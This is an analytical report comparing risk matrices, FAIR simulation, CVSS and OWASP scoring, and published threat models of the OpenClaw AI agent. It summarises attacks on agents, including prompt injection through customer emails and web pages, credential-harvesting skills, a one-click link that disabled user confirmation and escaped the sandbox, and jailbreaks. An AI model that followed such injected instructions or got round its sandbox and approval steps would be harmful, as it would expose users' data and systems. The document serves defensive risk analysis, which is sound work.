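Van hamme and colleagues define risk as likelihood times impact. The numbers in their matrix, including the booking company's scores of 9, 6 and 3, are the products you get by writing 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high. But nothing about the company makes a high impact three times as bad as a low one. Using 1, 2 and 5 instead would keep the categories in the same order but change the ranking of scenarios. With 1, 2 and 3, a scenario that is moderate on both scales scores 4 and ranks above one with low likelihood and high impact, which scores 3. With 1, 2 and 5, the first scenario still scores 4, but the second scores 5 and ranks higher.

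Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of scales to explain the problem. An ordinal scale supports only comparisons of order. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees, also supports addition and subtraction. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight, money or probability, where zero means none and twice the number means twice the amount. Multiplying ratings such as "high" and "moderate" can look reasonable once they are written as digits, but the digits still only show order.

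Organisations also combine likelihood and impact levels in different ways. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix with five levels of likelihood and four of consequence. Its printed scores fit a weighted sum, 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the consequence level, though Wall describes the rule as a product and found no stated reason for the weights. On this scale, an almost certain event with negligible consequences scores 2.6, below the 2.8 for a catastrophe that almost never happens. Multiplying the levels would reverse the order, with scores of 5 and 4.

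*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's safety framework that does this too, multiplying likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64. A hazard that is easy to detect gets a lower score. Krisper objects to the same feature in an engineering method, because detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe. Detection helps only if somebody can act in time.

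A team can avoid the arithmetic by keeping the two ratings separate. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* does this, and the system's owner supplies the impact level, from 0 to 3. In its tests on public software projects, where nobody could observe how the systems were deployed, it gives every technique the same impact level to avoid false precision.

### Reversed ranks and crowded cells

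Defining the categories with numbers makes them less arbitrary, but it doesn't make the scores reliable. Suppose the booking company defines low likelihood as under 10% a year, moderate as 10% to 50%, and high as above 50%. Low impact is a loss under $100,000, moderate is $100,000 to $1 million, and high is above $1 million. The expected loss in the table below is the yearly likelihood multiplied by the loss, or the average cost per year over a long period.

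| Scenario (invented figures) | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaks customer records | 8% | $6 million | $480,000 | 3 |
| Agent issues wrong refunds | 55% | $150,000 | $82,500 | 6 |
| Competitor copies source code | 1% | $1.2 million | $12,000 | 3 |

The refunds score twice as high as the leaked records, although their expected loss is less than a fifth as large. This is risk inversion, where a smaller risk gets the higher rating. The table also shows range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. The leaked records and the copied source code are in the same cell, but one has 40 times the expected loss of the other. The top impact category has no upper limit, so the gap could be larger.

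A military safety standard produces a similar inversion in an example Krisper takes from the risk analyst Tony Cox. One fuel system spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the standard's matrix ranks them by the size of each spill and puts the ten-pound spill first, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

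Rounding at the edge of a category can also decide the ranking. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks far more, 100 litres twice a year. The car scores 6. Twice a year falls between the categories "monthly" and "yearly", so the plane scores 4 if the analyst rounds down and 8 if the analyst rounds up.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Better categories would fix any one of these examples. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) asked whether careful design could prevent such errors in general. Cox treated likelihood and impact as numbers from 0 to 1 and their product as the true size of the risk, then set three conditions a coloured grid should meet. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the proofs.

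Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It follows that red and green cells can't share an edge. All points with the same risk $n$ lie on the curve

$$\text{likelihood} \times \text{impact} = n$$

which slopes downwards, because a higher impact needs a lower likelihood to keep the product the same. Draw the curve that crosses the middle of an edge between a red and a green cell. Near the crossing, part of the green cell lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. Red cells can't appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column either. Those cells include likelihoods or impacts close to zero, and therefore risks smaller than some in the green corner. A matrix that meets this condition needs at least three colours.

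Betweenness requires that a small increase in likelihood and impact never moves a risk straight from green to red. No two-by-two matrix can meet this requirement.

Consistent colouring starts from the idea that equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight. Cox therefore applies the idea only to the extreme colours, green and red. A cell must be green if its risks overlap with those of other green cells but not with those of red cells, and the reverse holds for red. Cells that fall between the two or overlap with both are yellow.

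With three colours and three equal categories on each axis, only one matrix meets all three conditions:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one permitted colouring, with red in the four cells at the top right and green along the left and bottom. Krisper reports two permitted colourings for a five-by-five matrix.

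Many executives would dislike this matrix because it colours an unlikely disaster green. It can also still rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A risk with likelihood 0.32 and impact 0.95 has a product of about 0.30 and is green, while one with 0.35 on both scales has a product of about 0.12 and is yellow. The conditions guarantee only that every red risk has a higher product than every green one. MATRA's matrix can't be tested in this way because its categories have no numerical boundaries.

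Risk matrices often fail to meet even the achievable standard. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports that most of the papers in one review contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. The other pairs include ties, and pairs whose categories overlap, which the matrix may order correctly but can't guarantee to.

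### When a coin would do better

Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example. It uses a two-by-two matrix that rates a hazard low if both values are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The hazards all lie on a line where likelihood equals some constant $z$ minus impact. If $z$ is 0.75 and each axis divides at 0.5, three hazards on the line could be:

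| Hazard | Likelihood | Impact | Matrix rating | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and serious | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |
| In between | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| Frequent and minor | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The hazard with the lowest rating is the largest risk. The same reversal holds all along this line, where every hazard rated low has a product above 0.125 and every hazard rated medium has a product below it. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low and medium hazards on the line in the wrong order, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right. A leader who particularly fears large losses might still want the rare, serious hazard ranked first, but that wouldn't justify ranking the frequent, minor one above the hazard in between.

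Such patterns are common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that organisations work hardest to prevent their most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rarer. A company-wide register that lists many small errors by AI tools and a few possible disasters is likely to have this pattern. The booking company's list is less exposed, because eight of its nine scenarios have the same impact rating.

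Vatanpour and colleagues tested the result on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still separated the low from the medium risks correctly. The researchers produced an inversion only by generating four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.50, while it rated a real virus with an estimated value of 10 low. The real data did show range compression, with risks in the low category differing by a factor of 1,000.

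The matrix may have performed adequately partly because the researchers used logarithmic scales, on which each category covers values ten times larger than the one below. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a team can get a rough measure of the risk by adding the two category numbers, but not by multiplying them. Even so, if the likelihood and the impact can each vary tenfold within a cell, the expected loss can vary a hundredfold.

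### Steps, routes and the rules that combine them

A team also has to combine likelihoods within a scenario before considering impact. MATRA takes the highest rating among the routes to each objective, then the lowest among the objectives. Unlike multiplication, these operations are valid on an ordinal scale because they use only the order of the categories. But they don't capture cumulative effects. An extra objective lowers the result only if it is harder than all the others, and an extra route raises it only if it is easier than all the others.

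Suppose an attack needs two steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

but the lowest-value rule gives 0.5. With five such steps, the true figure is about 0.03 and the rule still gives 0.5. The rule is exact only if the steps succeed or fail together, for instance because one missing control lets both through. In general, the chance of completing every step can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one, so the lowest-value rule gives the highest figure possible.

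The error goes the other way for alternative routes. With five independent routes at 0.2 each, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all five fail:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

The highest-value rule gives 0.2, the lowest figure possible. It would be right for an attacker who tries one route and gives up. 0.67 assumes that someone tries all five routes, that the attempts are independent, and that nobody at the company notices the failed ones. For an AI agent, the right figure is probably in between. All the routes pass through the same model, so a model that resists one hidden instruction may resist others. But any number of customers can try.

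A scenario with several objectives and several routes contains both errors, and their combined effect can make the rating too low or too high. If two objectives each have five independent routes, and each route has a 0.2 chance of success, the joint chance is about 0.45, but MATRA's rule gives 0.2. If each objective has a single route with a 0.5 chance, the joint chance is 0.25, but the rule gives 0.5. A team therefore can't defend its ratings as cautious estimates.

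The highest-value rule also hides partial improvements, such as the booking company's sandbox. If five routes each have a 0.2 chance of success, closing one lowers the chance of a successful attack from 0.67 to 0.59, but the rule still gives 0.2.

Multiplying the scores of independent steps is correct if the scores are probabilities. ATAG, the method for applications with several agents, multiplies risk scores that already include impact. The score for a path through two agents therefore includes impact twice and is neither a probability nor a loss.

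### Estimating annual loss with FAIR

The main alternative to scoring is to estimate quantities from the start. The best-known version is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from an industry consortium, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. It then divides both into factors that an analyst can estimate:

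- Loss event frequency is how often the organisation suffers a loss from the scenario in a stated period. It depends on two factors.
  - Threat event frequency is how often someone attempts the attack. It depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act when they do.
  - Vulnerability is the probability that an attempt causes a loss. The analyst can estimate it directly or by comparing the attackers' capability with the strength of the controls.
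- Loss magnitude is the cost of one event, in money. It is the sum of the primary loss and any secondary loss, such as fines or lost customers. Secondary loss follows only some events, so it has its own probability.

MATRA's likelihood corresponds roughly to vulnerability, and MATRA has no equivalent of threat event frequency.

The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* explains how to do the calculation. The analyst enters each factor as a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that it lies below the range and 5% that it lies above. The analyst also chooses a distribution, which specifies how likely each value is. A log-normal distribution suits losses because most incidents are cheap and a few are extremely expensive. Analysts should estimate the broadest factor for which they have good data, and break it down only when that helps. For instance, a company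 with years of records on lost laptops doesn't need to estimate the skill of laptop thieves.

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that it draws random values from the ranges many times over and records the results. If $A$ is the number of attempts to expect in a year, $V$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $X_i$ the cost of the $i$-th successful attack, the loss in one simulated year is

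$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i, \qquad N \sim \text{Poisson}(A \times V)$$

where $N$ is the number of successful attacks that year. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of zero, one, two or more independent events when the average rate is known. For each simulated year, the computer draws $A$ and $V$, uses them to draw $N$, draws a cost for each successful attack, and adds up the costs.

### A worked example for the support agent

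In one scenario, customers email hidden instructions to the booking company's agent to steal other customers' records. The ranges below are invented, and each has a log-normal distribution. Real ranges would have to come from attack tests, incident records or experts.

| Factor | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 6.3% | 20% |
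| Cost of a successful attack | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |

With enough simulated years, the results settle at these values:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Years with no loss | 76% |
| Years with at least one loss | 24% |
| Years with losses above $1 million | Between 4% and 5% |
| Average annual loss | About $170,000 |

The average is much higher than the $40,000 an analyst would get by multiplying the three middle values. Rare expensive years pull the average up, and a single best guess for each factor leaves them out. This is the main practical reason for entering ranges.

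The Open Group tells analysts not to report results more precisely than the inputs allow. With ranges this wide, one significant digit is enough, so a leader might read:

> We face about a one-in-four chance of losing money next year because a customer's email makes our AI agent leak records. The chance of losing more than $1 million is about one in twenty. On average we would lose around $200,000 a year, though in most years we would lose nothing. We are least sure of the number of attempts, which we guess is between one and ten a year.

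The simulation can also help the company decide whether to fund a control. Suppose the engineers expect that blocking the agent's routes for sending data would make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. The range for the chance of success becomes 0.2% to 2%, the chance of any loss in a year falls from 24% to about 3%, and the average annual loss falls to about $17,000. The company can compare the saving of roughly $150,000 a year with the cost of the control and the staff time it would take, which it couldn't do if it knew only that a matrix score had fallen from 9 to 3.

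A leader who prefers labels can still have them. The Open Group gives an example scale in which an average annual loss of $100,000 to $1 million is "moderate" and one of $1 million to $10 million is "high". The analyst calculates the loss in money before choosing a label, so the ranking doesn't depend on arithmetic with categories. The Open Group wants management to approve the boundaries between labels, since an analyst's own tolerance for loss is irrelevant.

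Wall also argues that a colour expresses how much the decision-maker minds a loss as well as how large the loss may be. In Wall's example, a simulation produces a range of total costs from earthquakes over 20 years. A decision-maker who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant. One whose threshold is above about 27.8 units doesn't, although the simulated costs are the same. Wall concludes that colours are meaningless unless the decision-maker has set them.

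The Open Group also recommends two warnings for risks that look small. A risk is "fragile" if only a single control keeps losses rare. It is "unstable" if losses are rare only because few people attempt the attack, and nothing would stop those who did. The second warning suits many AI agents, which may have had few losses so far because few people have tried to attack them.

### The case for keeping the matrix

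Krisper wants organisations to avoid risk matrices altogether. Cox concludes more mildly that matrices "should be used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), a guest article on aviation safety, quotes a passage in which Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and impact rise together.

Talbot (2023), a risk practitioner, defends risk matrices in *Yet another article about risk matrices* and blames most of their failures on bad design and careless use. Talbot's strongest reply is to the charge of ambiguity, arguing that two people will rate "sabotage" differently because it covers many different risks, and that no method could rate it well. Writing it as a full risk scenario removes much of the disagreement. Talbot also agrees that nobody should multiply the ratings, but considers this easy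 to fix because a team can look up the risk level in the grid instead.

That fix answers the objection about ordinal arithmetic but not Cox's, because the inversions Cox describes arise from the colours of the cells and remain when the cells contain no numbers. Talbot's reply, that hazards with negatively correlated likelihood and impact are hard for every method, is only partly true. An analyst with sound estimates for two hazards can multiply each hazard's likelihood by its impact and rank the two correctly, whatever the pattern across the rest of the register. FAIR has a different problem with correlation, because it assumes that its factors are independent. If skilled attackers both succeed more often and steal more when they do, a simulation that draws the two factors separately will underestimate losses in the worst years.

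Talbot answers the criticism that matrices have poor resolution by arguing that a register should rarely contain more than 20 or 30 risks, and that treating the top ten usually takes care of the next twenty. A short list reduces the number of ties, and a team can discuss the remaining ones individually, but it doesn't narrow the cells, so two risks with the same rating can still differ by a factor of 40. Talbot also points out that many successful organisations use matrices, but this is weak evidence because unsuccessful ones may use them just as much.

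Likelihood-and-impact scores are probably best used for screening. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a way to decide which issues need treatment first and which need no further attention for now. The document requires each axis to cover the full range of possible outcomes. Screening can work if the matrix is coloured to meet Cox's conditions, because it then never rates a larger risk green and a smaller one red. Vatanpour and colleagues also value the discussion that filling in a matrix prompts, and want the result to inform decisions without determining them.

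Another argument for matrices is that they suit cases with little data. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing harms from AI, cites research in which ordinal scales gave reproducible priorities when figures were scarce. But reproducible priorities can still be wrong, because two teams that use the same categories will make the same inversion in the refunds example.

The defenders of scoring have a stronger case when they point to the weaknesses of simulation. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, favours Monte Carlo methods but acknowledges that frequencies are hard to estimate for AI, partly because the usual vulnerability databases don't track failures such as invented answers. Huwyler's taxonomy sorts AI threats into nine domains and links them to types of business loss, which helps an analyst decide what to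 simulate but doesn't provide the frequencies.

The support agent example shows how much the result depends on the analyst's guesses. If the analyst had guessed 10 to 100 attempts a year instead of 1 to 10, the average annual loss would have been $1.7 million and the label would have changed from moderate to high. The simulation could not show which guess was better. The Open Group itself warns that modelling tools can give decision-makers too much confidence when the results are more precise than the inputs.

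Advocates of FAIR reply that a guess is easier to challenge when it is visible. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, concedes in a letter to NIST, *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* (2025), that stakeholders often doubt estimates based on expert judgement. It recommends varying each input to see which ones change the answer, and comparing past forecasts with what happened. Analysts can vary the inputs immediately, and doing so would have identified attempts per year as a figure worth researching. Comparing forecasts with outcomes takes longer. Krisper admits that years may pass before anyone can check an assessment of a rare event, and that this affects quantitative methods as much as matrices.

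The booking company could use a matrix to set aside minor problems and run a simulation only for the leak of customer records. The simulation is worth the effort there because the managing director has to decide whether to spend money and take work away from the agent.

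## Published threat models: different methods rank the same attacks differently

Several groups have published threat models of OpenClaw, the agent in the booking company example, which makes it useful for comparing risk rankings. OpenClaw's maintainers, a contributor to the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry non-profit), and MITRE each identified the attacks that matter most. They disagree about several attacks, and the maintainers' ranking is internally inconsistent.

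### OpenClaw's own risk matrix

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists 22 threats under ATLAS tactics. It covers the agent and ClawHub, the marketplace where users download extensions called skills. The maintainers rate 13 of the threats in a risk matrix. Each tactic also has its own page, where they describe every threat under it and state the residual risk.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Level in the matrix | Residual risk on the threat's own page |
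|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | High | Critical | Critical | Depends on the model |
| Malicious skill installed | High | Critical | Critical | High |
| Skill harvests credentials | Medium | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Attacker runs unauthorised commands | Medium | Critical | High | Critical |
| Indirect prompt injection | High | High | High | Depends on the model |
| Attacker bypasses command approval | Medium | High | High | High |
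| Attacker steals access tokens | Medium | High | High | High |
| Agent sends data to an outside web address | Medium | High | High | High |
| Attacker exhausts credits or computing power | High | Medium | High | High |
| Skill evades the marketplace's checks | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Attacker intercepts a pairing code | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Attacker poses as an approved sender | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
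| Attacker poisons a skill update | Low | High | Medium | High |

Credential harvesting and unauthorised commands are both rated medium likelihood and critical impact, but the overall risk is rated critical for credential harvesting and high for unauthorised commands. The risk level sets the priority, so the maintainers plan to address credential harvesting immediately and unauthorised commands in the next round. Their summary of recommendations doesn't list a fix for unauthorised commands, though fixes for earlier steps in the attack should help.

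OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* gives the rules for assigning risk levels. An attack with medium likelihood and critical impact is a high risk, while "full system compromise" is critical at any likelihood. That exception might explain the level given to credential harvesting, but it fits unauthorised commands better, since someone who can run any command on a computer has more or less taken it over. Read literally, the rules would rank unauthorised commands above credential harvesting, which is the opposite of the threat model's order.

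The tactic pages give reasons for the risk levels, but the reasons are inconclusive. According to OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*, credential harvesting is critical because skills run with the agent's privileges and no sandbox isolates them. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* lists two defences against unauthorised commands, an approval step and an optional sandbox, which could justify a lower risk level. But the same page rates the residual risk as critical because commands can reach the user's computer when the sandbox is off.

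The other mismatch is between exhausting the agent's resources, which is rated high risk, and evading the marketplace's checks, which is rated medium. Both have high likelihood and medium impact, a combination the rules don't mention. The maintainers have a sensible reason for the difference, since nothing currently limits how many messages one sender can submit, whereas OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* lists four layers of checks that a malicious skill has to get past. But the likelihood of evasion may already account for those checks, in which case the risk level counts them twice. If it doesn't, the matrix combines a likelihood before controls with a risk level after controls, and a reader can't tell which rows do this.

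The matrix and the tactic pages give the same rating to eight of the 13 threats, including all three in OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)*. Their ratings differ for unauthorised commands and for two threats in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*. A malicious skill is critical in the matrix and high on that page, while a poisoned update is medium in the matrix and high on the page. An earlier edition, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026), dated 4 February, suggests why the ratings for malicious skills differ. In that edition, the maintainers described the residual risk as critical, with "limited review". They have since added more scanning and lowered the rating on the threat's page, but the matrix still has the old one. Both editions are numbered 1.0-draft, so citing the version number doesn't identify which ratings a team used.

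OpenClaw's maintainers no longer give either kind of prompt injection a single risk label. *Execution (AML.TA0005)* describes the residual risk as model-dependent, with success rates from under 1% to over 80% depending on the model, its defences and how far the attacker adapts. This is more informative than "critical", but the matrix still has only one row for each kind of injection, whichever model the agent uses.

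Nine catalogued threats are missing from the matrix. One of them, in which an attacker manipulates the arguments the agent passes to its tools, is rated a high residual risk on its own page because the defence relies on the user's judgement. A busy reader would assume these threats are minor.

### Ratings for steps and ratings for attacks

The maintainers also describe three attack chains. In one, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past the marketplace's checks, and uses it to harvest credentials. The first and last steps are critical and have top priority. Evading the checks is a medium risk with the lowest priority in the matrix, even though the chain can't work without it.

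The ratings make sense if each describes a step in isolation, because getting past a scanner harms nobody until the skill does something. But a leader needs a rating for the whole theft, and none of the three chains has one. The maintainers' most urgent recommendations reflect the chains better than the matrix does. They recommend running skills in a sandbox, which would limit the damage from a skill that gets past the scanner, and checking the agent's output before sensitive actions.

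### MITRE's count of techniques

MITRE (2026) ranked attacks on OpenClaw without rating likelihood and impact separately. Its analysts mapped four cases to ATLAS, looked for the techniques that appeared most often, and used attack maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". These techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar's announcement of the results used the word "likeliest" for the techniques in its title.

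The four cases date from 25 January to 3 February 2026:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, obtained credentials for connected applications, and used the chat interface to gain full control of the container where the agent ran.
- Researchers published a poisoned skill as a demonstration and exploited flaws in the registry to make it look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
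- A researcher built a web link that, after one click, changed the agent's settings, turned off user confirmation, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The agent ran a script that planted further instructions in its future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

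Researchers carried out all four, so the count measures which techniques researchers chose, not which ones criminals use. MITRE also explains what makes each attack unique. A collection of unusual attacks is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor sample for estimating frequency.

Maturity doesn't help much either, because every technique that MITRE labelled in this investigation is either "demonstrated" or "realized". Ranking by maturity would put exfiltration through the agent's tools (realized) above prompt injection (demonstrated), although in many attacks the injection has to succeed before the agent sends anything out. Ranking by the number of cases would put injection higher. MITRE names both criteria but doesn't explain how to combine them. A technique also counts as "realized" if it has been used anywhere, and an attack on another company's AI product may be weak evidence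 of the risk to OpenClaw.

MITRE and the maintainers differ most clearly on attacks that change the agent's configuration. MITRE's analysts found that this was one of the common techniques. The maintainers leave it out of their matrix, and they rate its residual risk as medium on the technique's own page because the attacker needs local access. The one-click attack, however, changed the configuration through a web page. The maintainers may have fixed that flaw since, but it shows that a rating can depend on an assumption about access that a single new attack proves wrong.

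### Severity labels without likelihood

*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, applies MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI agent into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding market for plugins. Huang reviewed OpenClaw's code, tied most threats to particular files, and gave each threat a single severity label, with no separate likelihood rating. In the first six layers, 10 of the 34 threats are labeled critical and 11 high, so the labels alone wouldn't cut the list down to a page.

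In one case Huang provides almost everything needed to calculate a likelihood. New users pair with the agent by means of an eight-character code drawn from an alphabet of 29 characters, which gives about 500 billion possibilities. The code expires after an hour and at most three requests can be pending on a channel. An attacker who made a million guesses in that hour would have a chance of

$$\frac{3 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{29^8} \approx 0.000006$$

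or about one in 170,000. Huang labels this threat medium. Forged sender identities are also medium, though on some channels they may take far less luck.

How analysts divide an attack into threats can affect its ranking. For a malicious skill on ClawHub, Huang rates the poisoning of the skill registry medium but the execution of the skill's code critical. OpenClaw's maintainers cover publishing and installing such a skill in a single entry, which they rate critical. An executive comparing the two lists could conclude that the analysts agree or that they differ by two levels, depending on which of Huang's entries the executive read.

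The rankings differ more substantially for exposed control interfaces. Huang rates an interface that anyone on the network can reach without authentication as critical, and MITRE's first case involved hundreds of interfaces open to the internet. The closest threat in the maintainers' catalogue is scanning for exposed interfaces. They left it out of the matrix and described it as a medium residual risk in February. They also don't accept reports of public exposure as vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for a software project, because the interface accepts connections only from the same computer unless an operator changes the default. But a company whose own engineer changed the setting still bears the loss, so it should be wary of adopting a priority from a developer who is deciding which faults belong to the product.

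### Where the analyses agree

The recommendations overlap more than the rankings do. The maintainers want users to confirm sensitive actions, MITRE lists human approval among its mitigations, and Huang calls for explicit approval of commands that need special privileges. All three identify third-party skills with the agent's full privileges as a serious weakness, which is consistent with Van hamme and colleagues' recommendation to limit what a manipulated agent can do. A leader could fund approval steps and isolation for skills without first deciding whether prompt injection is a critical or high risk.

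MITRE also lists the mitigations for malicious links, sandbox escape and changes to the agent's configuration as still under investigation. Funding a control against these attacks may be premature, and a company may have to restrict or delay the deployment instead.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes several of OpenClaw's weaknesses in exactly the same words as MITRE's table, including its undifferentiated memory and its lack of approval for destructive operations. Either one analysis drew on the other or both used a common source, so a team that treated them as independent confirmations would be counting the same judgement twice. The maintainers also took their categories from ATLAS, so they and MITRE were more likely to notice the same attacks and miss the same ones.

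None of these three analyses ranks accidents such as the booking company's agent canceling paid bookings. The maintainers deliberately cover only adversarial threats.

### One team, two methods and 52 threats

When different analysts rank attacks on OpenClaw differently, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the analysts. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of the method in *LLM in the Middle*. They reviewed research on attacks against LLM systems, imagined a scenario for each of 52 threats, and scored every scenario with two widely used methods, CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating.

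CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a standard for scoring flaws in software. Its base score adds a number for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw to a number for the technical damage. If the damage stays within the component under attack, the formulas are

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

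$AV$ is the attacker's position (for instance, over a network or with physical access), $AC$ is the complexity of the attack, $PR$ is the privileges it requires and $UI$ is whether a user must act. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The analyst chooses a category for each variable, and the standard gives the number for that category. The total is rounded up to one decimal place and rated low if it is below 4, medium from 4, high from 7 and critical from 9. The formulas are slightly different for an attack that spreads to other components.

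The OWASP method uses ratings from 0 to 9. Likelihood is the average of eight: the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number, how easy the weakness is to discover and to exploit, how widely attackers know of it, and how likely the organisation is to detect an attack. Technical impact is the average of four: the loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, where accountability means being able to trace actions to a person. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. A grid then gives the severity:

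| Impact | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Note | Low | Medium |

The two methods give the same label to 29 of the 52 threats. OWASP gives a higher label to 17 and a lower one to 6.

| CVSS label | OWASP low | OWASP medium | OWASP high | OWASP critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (8 threats) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
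| Medium (29 threats) | 4 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| High (15 threats) | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Random labels in these proportions would have matched on about 17 threats, so 29 matches is better than chance but not impressive. That count also overstates the number of separate agreements, because six of the matches have identical ratings under both methods. Many of the 52 threats are variants of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and Moia and colleagues gave most of these variants nearly the same ratings.

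The choice of method could change which threats executives see. If a team reported the five highest-scoring threats under each method, using likelihood times impact as the OWASP score, only one threat would be certain to appear under both. Under CVSS, nine threats tie for third place at 7.6, and none of them is in OWASP's top five. Three of OWASP's top five score 7.5 under CVSS and miss the cut-off by 0.1 points. Because these scores are so close, the cut-off exaggerates the difference between the methods.

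### A low risk that is also a high risk

Exfiltration of user data is one of two threats that are low under CVSS and high under OWASP. Moia and colleagues gave both threats the same CVSS ratings. The attacker works over a network (0.85), the attack is complex (0.44), it needs no privileges (0.85) and a user has to take some action (0.62). The loss of confidentiality is low (0.22), with no loss of integrity or availability. The score is therefore

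$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 + 6.42 \times 0.22 \approx 3.03$$

which rounds up to 3.1 and is low.

Under OWASP, the eight likelihood ratings average 6.5 for one of the two threats and 6.25 for the other, so both likelihoods are high. Both threats score only 3 out of 9 for ease of discovery and ease of exploitation, consistent with the CVSS score, which also treats the attack as complex. The averages are high because the ratings for skill, number of attackers and awareness are all 9. CVSS has no equivalent of those three ratings, so it reflects how hard the attack is but not who might attempt it.

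The impact ratings are 6 for confidentiality, 0 for both integrity and availability, and 9 for accountability. They average 3.75, which is medium. Without accountability, the average would be 2, which is low, and the severity would fall from high to medium. Half of the two-level gap therefore comes from the accountability rating, which measures whether the company could trace the attacker. Few executives would guess this from the phrase "high risk of losing user data."

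Averaging can also hide a severe harm. For a typical jailbreak, Moia and colleagues rate the loss of integrity at 9, because the attacker controls the model's behaviour, but the other three kinds of loss at 1 or 2. The average is 3.25, which is barely medium. Under CVSS, the high loss of integrity dominates the impact score and helps bring the total to 7.6, which is high.

### Why 33.1 is medium and 32.1 is high

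OWASP's method ends with a label, but Moia and colleagues also multiplied the two averages to see how the values were distributed within the labels. One threat to availability has averages of 5.75 for both likelihood and impact:

$$5.75 \times 5.75 \approx 33.1$$

Another has a likelihood of 4.75 and an impact of 6.75:

$$4.75 \times 6.75 \approx 32.1$$

The threat with a product of 33.1 is rated medium because its likelihood and impact averages both fall just short of 6. One more point for loss of confidentiality or integrity would have raised its impact average to exactly 6 and its rating to high. The threat with a product of 32.1 is rated high because its impact average is above 6. Two threats with a much lower product, 19.9, are also rated high because their likelihood averages are just above 6 and their impact averages just above 3.

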